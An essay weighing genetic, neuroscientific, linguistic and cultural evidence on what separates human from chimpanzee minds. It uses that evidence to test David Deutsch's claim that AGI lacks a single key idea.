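Most of these changes do nothing noticeable. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium attributed most of the differences to random drift and thought that only a minority affected how the two species live and look. If 5 per cent matter, that leaves 875,000 changes. Listing them takes 1.6 megabytes, which is more than 5 per cent of the 23 megabytes needed for the full list. The remaining changes lie farther apart, on average about one in every 3,500 letters, so each takes more information to locate, and the total per change rises to about 14.8 bits. The 5 per cent is a guess, though comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection has preserved only about 5 to 10 per cent of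 the human genome.

The estimate omits insertions, deletions and duplications. If half of the 5 million insertions and deletions happened on the human side, and each takes 20 to 30 bits for its position, its length and any new letters, they add 6 to 9 megabytes to the 23. Yoo and colleagues found 41.9 million letters of duplicated DNA specific to humans, more than twice the number of single-letter changes. But an instruction to copy a passage of any length takes less than 100 bits, because it needs only the start and end of the original and the position of the copy. Ten thousand such instructions would fit in about 120 kilobytes, though later changes to the copies would add to this. So moving from 1 per cent to 15 per cent multiplies the number of differing letters by more than ten but lengthens the list much less.

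The estimate is too high in one respect, because it includes letters that many ordinary people lack and that therefore cannot be necessary for general intelligence. The consortium calculated that 14 to 22 per cent of the single-letter differences were variants among humans or among chimpanzees.

| Text | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Human genome, at two bits per letter | 775 megabytes |
| All single-letter human-lineage changes | 23 megabytes |
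| *War and Peace* in English | 3.3 megabytes |
| The 5 per cent of those changes assumed to matter | 1.6 megabytes |
| Code defining the nanoGPT language model | 16 kilobytes |

The programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote nanoGPT to show how simple it can be to build a language model, and about 300 lines of its code define the network. The lower estimate puts the genetic difference at a hundred times that length. Both descriptions are incomplete, because the code relies on a large software library and doesn't specify what the network will learn, while the genetic edits require an existing ape to modify.

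Deutsch's third claim therefore holds. Even 30 megabytes is about 4 per cent of the genome, and 1.6 megabytes is about a fifth of one per cent. But these figures are upper limits on the genetic change needed to produce a human mind, since they also include changes to feet, sweat glands, teeth and the immune system. Even the 1.6-megabyte limit is very loose for judging whether one idea is missing, because that is about as much text as half of *War and Peace* and could hold many ideas. Lowering the limit requires looking at particular changes.

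### Changes that affect the brain

Human and chimpanzee proteins are extremely similar. The consortium found that 29 per cent were identical and that the typical protein differed by only two amino acids, with one change in the human lineage and one in the chimpanzee lineage. Biologists have therefore tried to explain much of the difference between the species by studying the DNA that controls when and where genes are active.

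In 2006 Katherine Pollard and colleagues searched for stretches of DNA that had hardly changed in other animals but had changed quickly in humans. They called these human accelerated regions. The most extreme, HAR1, is 118 letters long. Humans and chimpanzees differ at 18 of those letters, while chimpanzees and chickens, whose ancestors separated some 300 million years ago, differ at only two. HAR1 is active in embryonic neurons that help organise the growing cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

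Biologists now know of roughly 3,000 human accelerated regions, most of them outside genes. Yoo and colleagues searched more broadly, for any stretch that had diverged unusually fast on the human branch, and found 3,268. One example is in *ADCYAP1*, a gene that is less active in certain neurons of the motor cortex in humans than in macaques. The gene is similarly less active in the corresponding neurons of songbirds, which need those neurons to sing. The parallel is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the change helps people speak.

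In 2015, Lomax Boyd, Debra Silver and colleagues gave mouse embryos either the human or the chimpanzee version of HARE5, an accelerated region that regulates a gene involved in brain growth. The versions differ by 16 letters. The human one became active earlier and more strongly, and the embryos that carried it had brains about 12 per cent larger.

The genes with the strongest evidence arose by duplication, so a count of single-letter differences misses their origin. *ARHGAP11B* began as a partial copy of an older gene about five million years ago. When Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put it into mouse embryos in 2015, stem cells in the developing cortex multiplied, and in about half the cases the normally smooth cortex began to fold. A year later the same laboratory traced the effect to a single-letter change, from C to G, which makes cells cut the gene's message in a new place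 and gives the protein a different ending. Without that change, the copy did not have the effect. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues added the gene to marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex, and the fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex.

*NOTCH2NL* also affects growth, by boosting a signal that keeps stem cells dividing before they turn into neurons. Humans have several working copies, while chimpanzees have only defective ones. In 2018, Ian Fiddes and colleagues deleted the gene from human stem cells and grew them into small pieces of brain-like tissue, where the cells turned into neurons too soon. The same year, Ikuo Suzuki and colleagues reported adding extra *NOTCH2NL* to human cortical stem cells, which then multiplied more and eventually produced more neurons. People who lack a nearby stretch of chromosome 1 often have small heads, and people with an extra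 copy of it often have large ones. Many of those with the deletion have only mild learning difficulties or none, so a full-sized human brain does not seem essential to human thought.

*SRGAP2C* affects how neurons connect. It is an incomplete copy of the gene *SRGAP2* that arose more than two million years ago, and its protein binds to the original gene's protein and blocks it. In 2012 Cécile Charrier, Franck Polleux and colleagues introduced it into mouse neurons. The neurons' spines, small bumps where they receive most of their excitatory connections, matured more slowly and became longer and more numerous, as they are in humans. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported that cortical neurons in mice with the gene received more connections from other parts of the cortex.

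These look like many changes, since they arose separately, some millions of years apart, and act in different ways. Yoo and colleagues also list a fourth family of duplicated genes, *TBC1D3*, among those with experimental links to the growth of the frontal cortex. They think their results challenge the prevailing view that subtle changes in gene regulation contributed most to the differences between ape species, and they give more weight to duplications and rearrangements. On either view, there are at least hundreds of candidates.

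Most of the known changes also give the brain more stem cells, more time to grow or more connections. None of the experiments produced a new kind of circuit. One would expect this if humans had the ingredients of an ape mind in larger amounts, perhaps enough to cross a threshold. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) goes further and finds no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack. The Panda's Thumb cites a 2005 study that found that differences in gene activity between humans and chimpanzees are particularly small in the brain.

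However, experiments detect some kinds of change more easily than others. Researchers can weigh a mouse's brain or count its dendritic spines, but a mouse embryo might show nothing unusual if one of the 3,268 regions changed how neurons handle information. Deutsch could also accept every gene on the list and say that they made one further change possible, as centuries of work on numerals made zero possible. The single-letter change in *ARHGAP11B* shows that a tiny change can have large effects on a brain, but not that any tiny change had the effect Deutsch has in mind, and nobody has identified a candidate.

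### The genomic bottleneck

Even the whole genome is far too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or some 10¹⁴ connections in total. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits. Listing every connection would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, but the genome's 3 billion letters hold only about 6 × 10⁹. The genome is too small by a factor of about 600,000, even if it described nothing else in the body.

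The exact factor depends on the assumptions. *Lost in translation* assumes only one bit per connection, which gives 10¹⁴ bits, still more than 16,000 times what the genome can hold. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a plain list of a mouse brain's connections would take about 10 terabytes. By contrast, the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* can hold 200 million bits, and a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons needs only about 90,000, according to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*.

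Zador concludes that the genomes of larger animals must encode rules for wiring a brain. A very short rule can determine any number of connections. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Real brains seem to repeat similar modules many times, and the visual and auditory cortices have quite similar wiring.

The same reasoning applies to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. If all 184 million bits of the single-letter changes were used only to identify connections, they could identify about 5 million, or one in every 20 million in the brain. So human abilities cannot come from a large stock of inborn facts that apes lack, stored connection by connection. Evolution must have changed the rules by which a brain grows and learns. This supports Deutsch's view that the difference is something compact with large consequences. But a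 rule such as "let the stem cells divide a few more times" is also compact, and knowing it would not teach an engineer how to write a program that thinks.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how far rules can replace a list of connection strengths. They started with an artificial neural network of 636,010 adjustable numbers that learned to recognise handwritten digits with about 98 per cent accuracy. They gave each artificial neuron a ten-digit binary tag. A much smaller network, which they treated as a genome, received the tags of two neurons and had to produce the strength of the connection between them. They trained the two networks in alternation until the small one generated wiring that already worked. A small network of 1,973 numbers generated a large one that recognised 94 per cent of digits before any training of its own. With 613 numbers, about a thousandth of the original, accuracy was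 79 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Performance also held up on a video game in which the player shoots down enemy ships, when they compressed the network about 3,500-fold.

A small amount of information can therefore encode a good deal of inborn skill. It is less clear whether it can also encode an ability to learn, which is mostly what general intelligence is. In a harder test with colour photographs, networks built from a compressed "genome" started at a higher level than untrained ones but improved no faster. A genome for handwritten digits slightly slowed a network's learning to recognise items of clothing. But when the team transferred only the first layers from the photograph task to a task with house numbers, the compressed version learned faster than a direct copy. This is some evidence that a bottleneck preserves what is generally useful and drops the detail, but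 the tasks were narrow and closely related.

A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), again found that a simple generating network could produce wiring that performed as well as directly trained wiring and withstood noise better. Oddly, among directly trained networks, the connections within each module were harder to compress in networks trained for an easier task than in those trained for a more difficult one. The number of bits in a working network may therefore be a poor guide to how hard its task is, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring from a small genetic difference that a problem is easy.

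### What the egg and the womb pass on

All these estimates assume that DNA carries the difference between human and chimpanzee minds. A reader in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that the mother might control which genes are active in the foetus and so help to shape its brain. DNA has no effect unless a cell reads it, and the first cell gets its machinery from the mother's egg.

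Experiments show that such influences exist. In 2005 Yong-Hua Sun and colleagues put the nuclei of carp cells, which contain nearly all the DNA, into goldfish eggs whose nuclei they had removed. The resulting fish looked like carp but had about as many vertebrae as goldfish. In 2003 Darlene Francis and colleagues transferred mouse embryos of one strain to mothers of another, and had mothers of that other strain rear the young. In several tests the mice behaved like the strain that had carried and raised them. By contrast, Zador notes that deer mice reared by foster mothers of a different species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. But the foster mothers took over only after birth, so this does not exclude an effect of the womb.

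The objection is weaker than these results make it seem, because human wombs and eggs differ from those of chimpanzees largely through the mother's own DNA, and those differences are already on the list of edits. A difference would add to the list only if it passed from mother to daughter outside DNA and persisted for much of the time since the two lineages separated, which Yoo and colleagues estimate happened between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Chemical marks on DNA can affect which genes a cell uses, and some pass to offspring, but mammals erase most of them in every generation. *Constructive connectomics* treats the capacity of the fertilised egg as the main limit on the genetic and epigenetic information available for building a brain. Nobody has measured how much of that information lies outside the DNA, so the estimate in bits might be somewhat too low, but there is no sign that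 it misses most of the difference.

The reader also suggested culture, which clearly does persist outside DNA and can grow without genetic change. Apes raised in human homes have not acquired a human range of abilities, so some of the genetic changes must be necessary. Those changes may only enable a child to learn what other people already know.

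## What the genetic changes did to the human mind

A small genetic change could give a mind an operation that no other animal has, make the brain grow larger, or make children pay more attention to their elders. Any of these would take little DNA, so the size of the genetic difference cannot show which happened. Deutsch's argument depends on the answer, because only a new operation would be a principle of thought that somebody could discover and write into a program.

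### Merge

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick have proposed something close to what Deutsch has in mind. They hold that human language rests on one mental operation, Merge, which takes two units and joins them into a new unit. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, an essay that Chomsky and Berwick co-wrote, build up the phrase "ate the apples" in this way. Merge joins "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}, then treats the result as a single unit and joins it to "ate":

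{ate, {the, apples}}

The result can become part of a larger unit, and this can repeat without limit, so a finite vocabulary yields an unlimited number of sentences. The brackets show which words belong together, not the order in which people say them.

Merge can also join a unit to one of its own parts. In "guess what boys eat", the word "what" stands for the thing eaten and so belongs beside "eat", but speakers put it at the front. On this account, Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}} and then joins that unit to the "what" inside it, giving {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers pronounce only the first "what". The same operation therefore both nests phrases and makes them appear to move.

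Chomsky regards language as mainly an instrument of thought, and speech as a way of making some of the results audible. A creature that already had concepts could use Merge to combine them into thoughts nobody had had before. This is much like Deutsch's jump to universality.

Bolhuis and colleagues argue that the change was recent and sudden. Children of any ancestry learn any language equally well, which suggests that the ability has not changed much since human populations separated. Anatomically modern humans appeared about 200,000 years ago, but the oldest undisputed symbolic objects, such as pierced shell beads, are only about 100,000 years old. In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky suggested that a single mutation slightly rewired the brain. They argued that Merge could not have evolved gradually, because an animal either has it or lacks it, and no series of small steps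 leads from a finite number of expressions to an infinite one.

### Whether one mutation could have done it

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, call this last step the "no half-Merge" fallacy. An operation that is simple to describe may still need a complicated mechanism. Nobody can say what half-counting or half-walking on two legs would be either, but biologists do not conclude that counting and walking on two legs each came from one mutation. Martins and Boeckx know of no case in which a single mutation produced a new behaviour.

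They also suggest how Merge might have evolved in two steps. Our ancestors might first have joined separate units, as in {the, apples}, and only later have joined a unit to one of its own parts, which they think takes more memory. They offer this only to show that a simple formal description does not imply a single mutation. In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) reply that each step is really Merge with an added restriction ("only separate units", "only a unit and its part"), so evolution would have had to produce two complicated operations before the simple one that includes them both. This is a good objection to the two-step proposal, but it does not show that Merge arose from a single mutation. Berwick and Chomsky agree that, in general, an operation's simplicity does not determine how many evolutionary steps led to it, and that many steps came before Merge.

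They had also argued that there was too little time for several mutations to spread. de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested this argument with a model that grants most of Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions. A mutation has to arise, and then it has to spread instead of dying out by chance. If its carriers have on average 1 + *s* children for every one that others have, a mutation that starts in a single person spreads to everyone with a probability of about

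1 − *e*^(−2*s*/(2+*s*)).

A mutation with *s* = 1, which means twice as many children, has a 49 per cent chance of spreading. For *s* = 0.1 the chance is 9 per cent, so the larger mutation is about five times as likely to spread.

But large mutations are much rarer. In the model, the share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is *e*^(−30*s*), which is about 5 per cent for *s* = 0.1 and about one in ten trillion for *s* = 1. In simulations by de Boer and colleagues, populations practically never reached a total advantage of 1 in one step. They usually needed a moderate number of mutations, some of them fairly large, with advantages between 0.1 and 0.4.

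The number 30 comes from a small set of measurements on viruses, the only kind of organism for which such data were easy to get. De Boer and colleagues rounded it in favour of large mutations, and the gap is so wide that the exact value hardly matters. Their choice of a total advantage of 1 matters more. If Merge had given the first people who had it only a tenth more children, one in twenty beneficial mutations would have been large enough, and such a mutation could still have spread through most of a small population in a few hundred generations. So the model refutes the claim that several mutations were less likely than one huge one, but it does not rule out a single mutation with a modest benefit.

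Deutsch's view requires that Merge, or something like it, is a single principle and is what apes lack. It does not require a single mutation, since evolution could have assembled one principle in many steps. The evidence is mixed. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) argues that Merge combines separate properties, such as joining exactly two units at a time, applying to its own output and moving phrases, and that combining them makes them look like one indivisible operation. Palazzolo (2025), in *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, proposes that human syntax grew out of simpler nesting with a fixed limit, which some living animals may have. People also struggle with deep nesting. Few can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", although Merge can build it. Chomsky attributes this to limited memory rather than a limit in Merge itself. That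 is reasonable, but an opponent could argue that apes also have Merge and are held back only by memory.

Merge also doesn't explain how people criticise their conjectures. Criticism is half of what Deutsch means by thinking, and people have to do it in Popper's account. Merge could assemble a conjecture, but it assembles true, false and pointless ones equally well.

### A larger primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel takes the opposite view, that the human brain is a very large but otherwise ordinary primate brain. Older methods estimated the number of neurons from thin slices of brain, even though neuron density varies greatly from place to place. Her laboratory instead breaks the tissue down into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely, then counts the nuclei in samples.

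The counts showed that brains of the same weight can hold very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, neurons get bigger as they become more numerous, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, so the brain weighs only about 11 times as much. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used these rules to predict what a 1.5-kilogram brain should contain and compared the predictions with the human count. For comparison, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, give figures for elephants, whose brains are about three times as heavy as ours.

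| Brain | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | 12 billion | 2 billion |
| Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | 93 billion | 25 billion |
| Human brain (counted) | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant brain (counted) | 257 billion | about 6 billion |

Humans have roughly the total number of neurons that the primate rule predicts, and rather fewer in the cortex. Elephants have three times as many neurons as we do, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Great apes have far fewer cortical neurons than we do, with 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. In *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel concludes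 that our advantage is having the most cortical neurons of any animal.

Growing a human brain may need little new genetic information. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the brain's size mainly to fast foetal brain growth continuing into infancy, after changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes. This fits biologists' findings on most of the brain-related genes they have tested.

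These neuron counts are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that the data support anything between 61 and 99 billion neurons for the human brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists three studies of the cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individuals within each study differed by a factor of two or more. Even the lowest average is above the chimpanzee figure, but close to the gorilla's.

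The claim that humans have the most cortical neurons of any animal is weaker still. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex. They counted neurons in slices of tissue, but *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) gives only 6 to 11 billion for large-brained species such as whales and elephants. If Mortensen's estimate is right, the number of cortical neurons cannot by itself explain human abilities. Gorillas raise the same problem. They have about 40 per cent more cortical neurons than chimpanzees, but nobody has shown that they are cleverer, and it is chimpanzees that use many tools in the wild.

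Anatomists also disagree about whether the human brain is an evenly enlarged primate brain. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century figures, which put the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, at nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel's team, however, found the same proportion of neurons there in humans as in other primates. If the region is disproportionately large in humans, the human brain is less ordinary than she says, but enlarging one region would still not be a new principle of thought.

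### How more capacity could look like a new ability

Counting neurons does not explain why having more of them should let an animal use grammar or do algebra. Herculano-Houzel suggests that neurons work in combinations, so the benefits may grow much faster than the number of neurons and may cross a threshold. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi try to say where such a threshold could lie. They argue that evolution increased one general quantity, the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They reject what they call silver bullets, such as an inborn module for language or for working out what others are thinking. A language module would not explain human skill with tools or mathematics, and humans do better than other primates at almost everything, even dull tasks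 that no special module could have evolved to solve.

One such task is to find the odd one out among three wooden objects. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds 96. Humans are also estimated to be able to remember about 50 times as many pictures as baboons.

Cantlon and Piantadosi then argue that a mind with too little memory cannot detect some rules. Someone who sees ABAB can summarise it as "AB, twice", but a learner who can hold only three items sees ABA and has no reason to suspect repetition. They ran a computer model that looks for the shortest rule generating a given sequence. For very short sequences, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Rules became shorter than the sequences they generated once the model could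 hold more than four or five items. A small increase in memory could therefore let an animal find patterns that its ancestors could not have found, however long they had.

This is a good explanation of how a difference in degree can produce what looks like a difference in kind. Cantlon and Piantadosi also offer a theorem, but it supports less than they claim. It concerns computers whose working memory may grow with the length *n* of the input. If the memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, the computer can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed memory could also recognise. It could not, for example, check that every opening bracket has a partner in a text of any length. They conclude that a small increase in memory can bring a new class of abilities. But ape and human brains both have a fixed size. Tripling a fixed memory raises the limit on how deeply nested the brackets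 can be but doesn't remove it, so both brains fall in the same class under the theorem. A person can escape the limit by using pencil and paper, as Cantlon and Piantadosi note when they call writing a way of extending capacity, but in that case part of the human advantage lies outside the brain.

Their measurements may also reflect more than capacity, because a subject has to know that order matters to do well on a test of sequence memory. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that many animals never work this out, because in most experiments the order has no natural connection with the reward. They dropped a paper plug and a treat into an opaque tube. If the plug went in first, it held the treat in the tube; otherwise the treat fell through into a locked box. People learned to tell the orders apart more easily in this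 version than in one where the treat came from an unrelated container. One chimpanzee succeeded after 324 trials, whereas bonobos in an earlier study with coloured screens had failed after 2,400. The results from children are stronger evidence than a single chimpanzee, since those tested without the causal connection found the task difficult until they were 10 or 11. They could surely remember two items, so they probably lacked the expectation that order would matter, which people may learn from years of reading, counting and following instructions.

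### Inherited know-how

The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Cecilia Heyes and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich think that kind of learning is most of the answer. They hold that a modest change in how humans learn from one another allowed cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Tomasello compares it to a ratchet because each generation keeps what the last one achieved and builds on it.

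Few educated ancient Greeks could have multiplied 47 by 86 as quickly as a ten-year-old can now on paper. She uses place value, zero and long multiplication, which other people invented and somebody taught her, and which now look like part of her intelligence. A chimpanzee has to solve most problems with what it can find out in one lifetime, so a test that compares it with her partly measures what she has learned from thousands of years of other people's work.

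Henrich goes further and argues that people often benefit from knowledge they do not understand. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. They follow the whole procedure because their mothers did. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a clever person experimenting on her own would probably stop there. The remaining cyanide would then harm her over years, too slowly for her to notice the cause.

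In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues produced a similar effect in the laboratory. Volunteers moved four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, and each started with the previous person's results. The wheels became faster over five such generations, but the later volunteers understood the physics no better than the earlier ones. This is a problem for Deutsch's view that a person copying a skill has to work out what each action is for. He could answer that the volunteers were still guessing and testing, and that the women understand the purpose of the procedure, if not the chemistry. But technology can clearly improve without anybody having a good explanation of it.

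The culture theorists disagree about what the genes supply. Tomasello thinks humans evolved special abilities for sharing attention and goals. Infants begin to point things out and follow another person's attention at around nine to twelve months, and he sees this as the start of an inborn way of cooperating that apes lack. Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children learn even these tools of social learning from other people. She thinks the inborn part is small: a friendlier temperament, a stronger interest in faces and voices, and more powerful versions of the learning and memory that other animals have. In her view, imitation, language and the ability to understand other people's minds are like literacy, which changes the brain of everyone who acquires it, though nobody thinks it evolved genetically.

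Some evidence favours Heyes. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly over their first nine weeks and reported in 2016 that they found no imitation, though psychologists had long believed that newborns copy facial gestures. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults who had learned Nicaragua's new sign language in its early years had few signs for thinking and knowing, and did badly at predicting what a person with a false belief would do. Two years after the first test, these adults had learned more such signs from younger signers, and they did better. People seem to learn at least some of their skill at reading minds through conversation.

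Cantlon and Piantadosi use the apes raised among humans against theories that rely on an inborn interest in others. They argue that such an interest mainly changes how often a child encounters something worth learning. These apes had many such encounters and still fell behind, so they must learn more slowly. Heyes can accept this, since she also assumes that humans have better general learning, but Tomasello would say that these apes lack shared attention. Chimpanzees can also learn from others what they could not discover themselves. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported in 2024 that none of 66 chimpanzees solved a puzzle box in three months, but 14 learned to do so after the experimenters trained a demonstrator in each group. On present evidence, only humans keep adding improvements to what they learn from others.

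### What each account implies for AI

If Merge is what set the human mind apart, the key idea is a principle, as Deutsch expects. But programmers already had this principle by around 1960, when the programming language Lisp could build lists out of lists without limit, and it wasn't enough to make Lisp think. Chomsky's theory accounts for that, because Merge needs concepts to combine and Lisp has none. An engineer who accepted the theory would have to look for the missing part in the concepts, or in how a machine criticizes the thoughts it has formed.

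Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts suggest that the genetic changes added computing power. Cantlon and Piantadosi compare this with AI, where general methods with more computing power overtook programs built on expert knowledge in speech recognition, chess and vision. In their view, no key idea evolved in the last six million years because none was needed. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2026) takes a similar idea further, arguing that if human intelligence is a matter of processing, chatbots can easily attain it because they already exceed people in speed, memory and the absorption of information.

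According to the culture theorists, a machine would mostly need access to what people already know and the ability to learn from it. Language models are trained on far more text than any person could read. If the theorists are right, these models should acquire a great deal of human ability without a new principle of thought, and the remaining question would be whether they can add to human knowledge as people do.

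These three theories can be combined. A larger memory makes it easier to learn from others, and what people learn from others, such as writing, extends memory. A combination seems to me to fit the evidence on brains, genes and learning best, and it contains no single principle that corresponds to Deutsch's idea. But it does not rule one out, because none of the theories explains in detail how a person comes up with a new explanation.

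### Observations that would separate them

Supporters of Merge and supporters of capacity explain one result differently. The bonobo Kanzi could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", so he used word order. In 2017 the linguist Robert Truswell examined Kanzi's responses to requests that joined two things with "and", such as requests to bring two objects at once. Kanzi carried out only about a fifth of them, while the child tested alongside him managed about two thirds. Truswell concluded that Kanzi did not group words into larger units. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the failure to the burden on his memory. An experimenter could test these explanations by giving apes such requests in printed symbols that stay in view. If the apes then succeeded, memory was the obstacle. If they still failed, but could follow equally long requests that required no grouping,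 they would more likely lack Merge.

If a recent mutation produced Merge, it should be among the genetic changes that practically all living people share and Neanderthals lacked. Martins and Boeckx point out that geneticists can now list these changes, and they think it unlikely that any one of them produced a mental operation. It would be strong evidence against their view if someone with the older version of one of these genes had a normal memory but could not nest one phrase inside another.

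Separating capacity from culture is harder, because children acquire both at once. If general capacity explains the human advantage, that advantage should appear early and on every kind of problem. But at two and a half, children outperform chimpanzees mainly on social tasks, which fits Tomasello's view better. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that the decisive growth in capacity comes after about age three, but by then children have also had three years of teaching. It would help to compare children and apes who learn simple tasks equally fast, and see whether the children still gain more from watching others.

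Archaeology can separate the two over longer periods, since culture can change while brains stay much the same. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) examines sequences of marks that some of the first modern humans in Central Europe left on objects. The sequences are varied enough that they could have carried about as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform, the accounting signs that preceded writing in Mesopotamia more than 5,000 years ago. Nobody knows what the marks meant. But if their makers were capable of a system of conventional signs, some 35,000 years passed before people turned one into writing, and a further increase in brainpower isn't needed to explain why they finally did.

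## Whether a small change to an ape is a small step for a machine

A fairly short list of genetic edits separates humans from apes, whichever theory of the human mind is right. Deutsch infers from this that AI may be missing a single idea. But evolution made those edits to an animal that could already see, climb, remember and learn, and engineers building AI have no such animal to start from.

### The parts that apes already have

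In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a reader of Deutsch's essay objected that the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees does not show how hard it is to build what they have in common. Suppose that intelligence needs four parts, A, B, C and D, and that humans have all four but chimpanzees lack D. D then explains why humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, but D alone would not make anything intelligent. The small genetic difference shows that making chimpanzees cleverer would not require changing most of their genes. A machine would also need A, B and C, and the reader pointed out that nobody yet had a machine fully at the level of a chimpanzee.

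In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that evolution has worked on seeing and moving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract thought only recently. If he was right, A, B and C could be most of the work.

### Description length depends on the starting point

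The *description length* of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it, given what is already available. Mathematicians write K(*x* | *y*) for the description length of *x* when *y* is available, and K(*x*) when nothing is. One way to describe a human is to describe an ape and then list the changes, so

K(human) ≤ K(ape) + K(human | ape) + a small overhead for combining the two.

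Comparing the human and ape genomes limits how much information is needed to specify a human given an ape, K(human | ape). It doesn't limit how much is needed to specify the ape itself, K(ape), and an engineer who starts without an ape has to supply that information too.

Software shows how far apart these quantities can be. A route planner with a billion characters of code might find any train journey with up to two changes but never one with three, because one wrong character makes it stop searching too early. To correct it, a programmer has to specify a position among a billion, which takes about 30 bits, and a new character, which takes 8. So about 38 bits give the program an ability it lacked.

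Those 38 bits are useless to somebody with an empty computer, who needs the whole program, probably more than 100 megabytes even after compression. They are also useless to somebody who only has a good spreadsheet program, who can reuse its code for opening files and drawing windows but still has to write everything that deals with maps and timetables. The spreadsheet may be far better at arithmetic than the route planner, but that hardly shortens the job.

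The same three starting points exist for a human mind.

| Already available | Still to specify | Limit that follows from the genomes |
|---|---|---|
| An ape | The changes on the human side | About 30 megabytes, or under 2 if only one change in twenty matters |
| A cell that can read DNA, but no DNA | The whole human genome | 775 megabytes, or roughly 40 to 80 if only 5 to 10 per cent of it matters |
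| A present AI system | Whatever the system lacks | No lower than the limit for the whole genome |

On these rough figures, the part of the genome that matters is about 25 to 50 times as long as the edits that matter. Much of that part concerns livers and bones, so the ratio doesn't measure how complicated an ape's mind is. But what Deutsch leaves out of his argument could be much larger than what he counts.

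The limit for the whole genome also holds only if running time is ignored. A gene specifies the order of the building blocks in a protein, and chemistry then folds the protein into a working shape without further instructions. A programmer would have to either simulate the chemistry, which would be far too slow for a whole brain, or work out what the chemistry achieves and program that directly. The shortest program that produces a mind might therefore be too slow to use, and a usable one might be longer.

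### Whether the human part could run without the ape

Deutsch has a possible answer. He thinks an ordinary laptop with the right program could be a universal explainer. People who are blind or paralysed create explanations as well as anybody else, so an ape's eyesight and climbing are not essential. If the genetic edits added a self-contained program, an engineer could run D without first building A, B and C. In the route planner, this would be like adding a new file that uses none of the existing code. Such a file could be copied to another machine, whereas a corrected character works only in the code it corrects.

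Geneticists have so far found changes that look more like adjustments. Genes such as *NOTCH2NL* and *SRGAP2C* affect how a brain grows and would do nothing without one. Making fire, Deutsch's own example, also relies on older abilities. The learner has to recognise the wood, remember the order of the actions and want a fire. Blind people lack one sense but still have the rest of a primate's brain.

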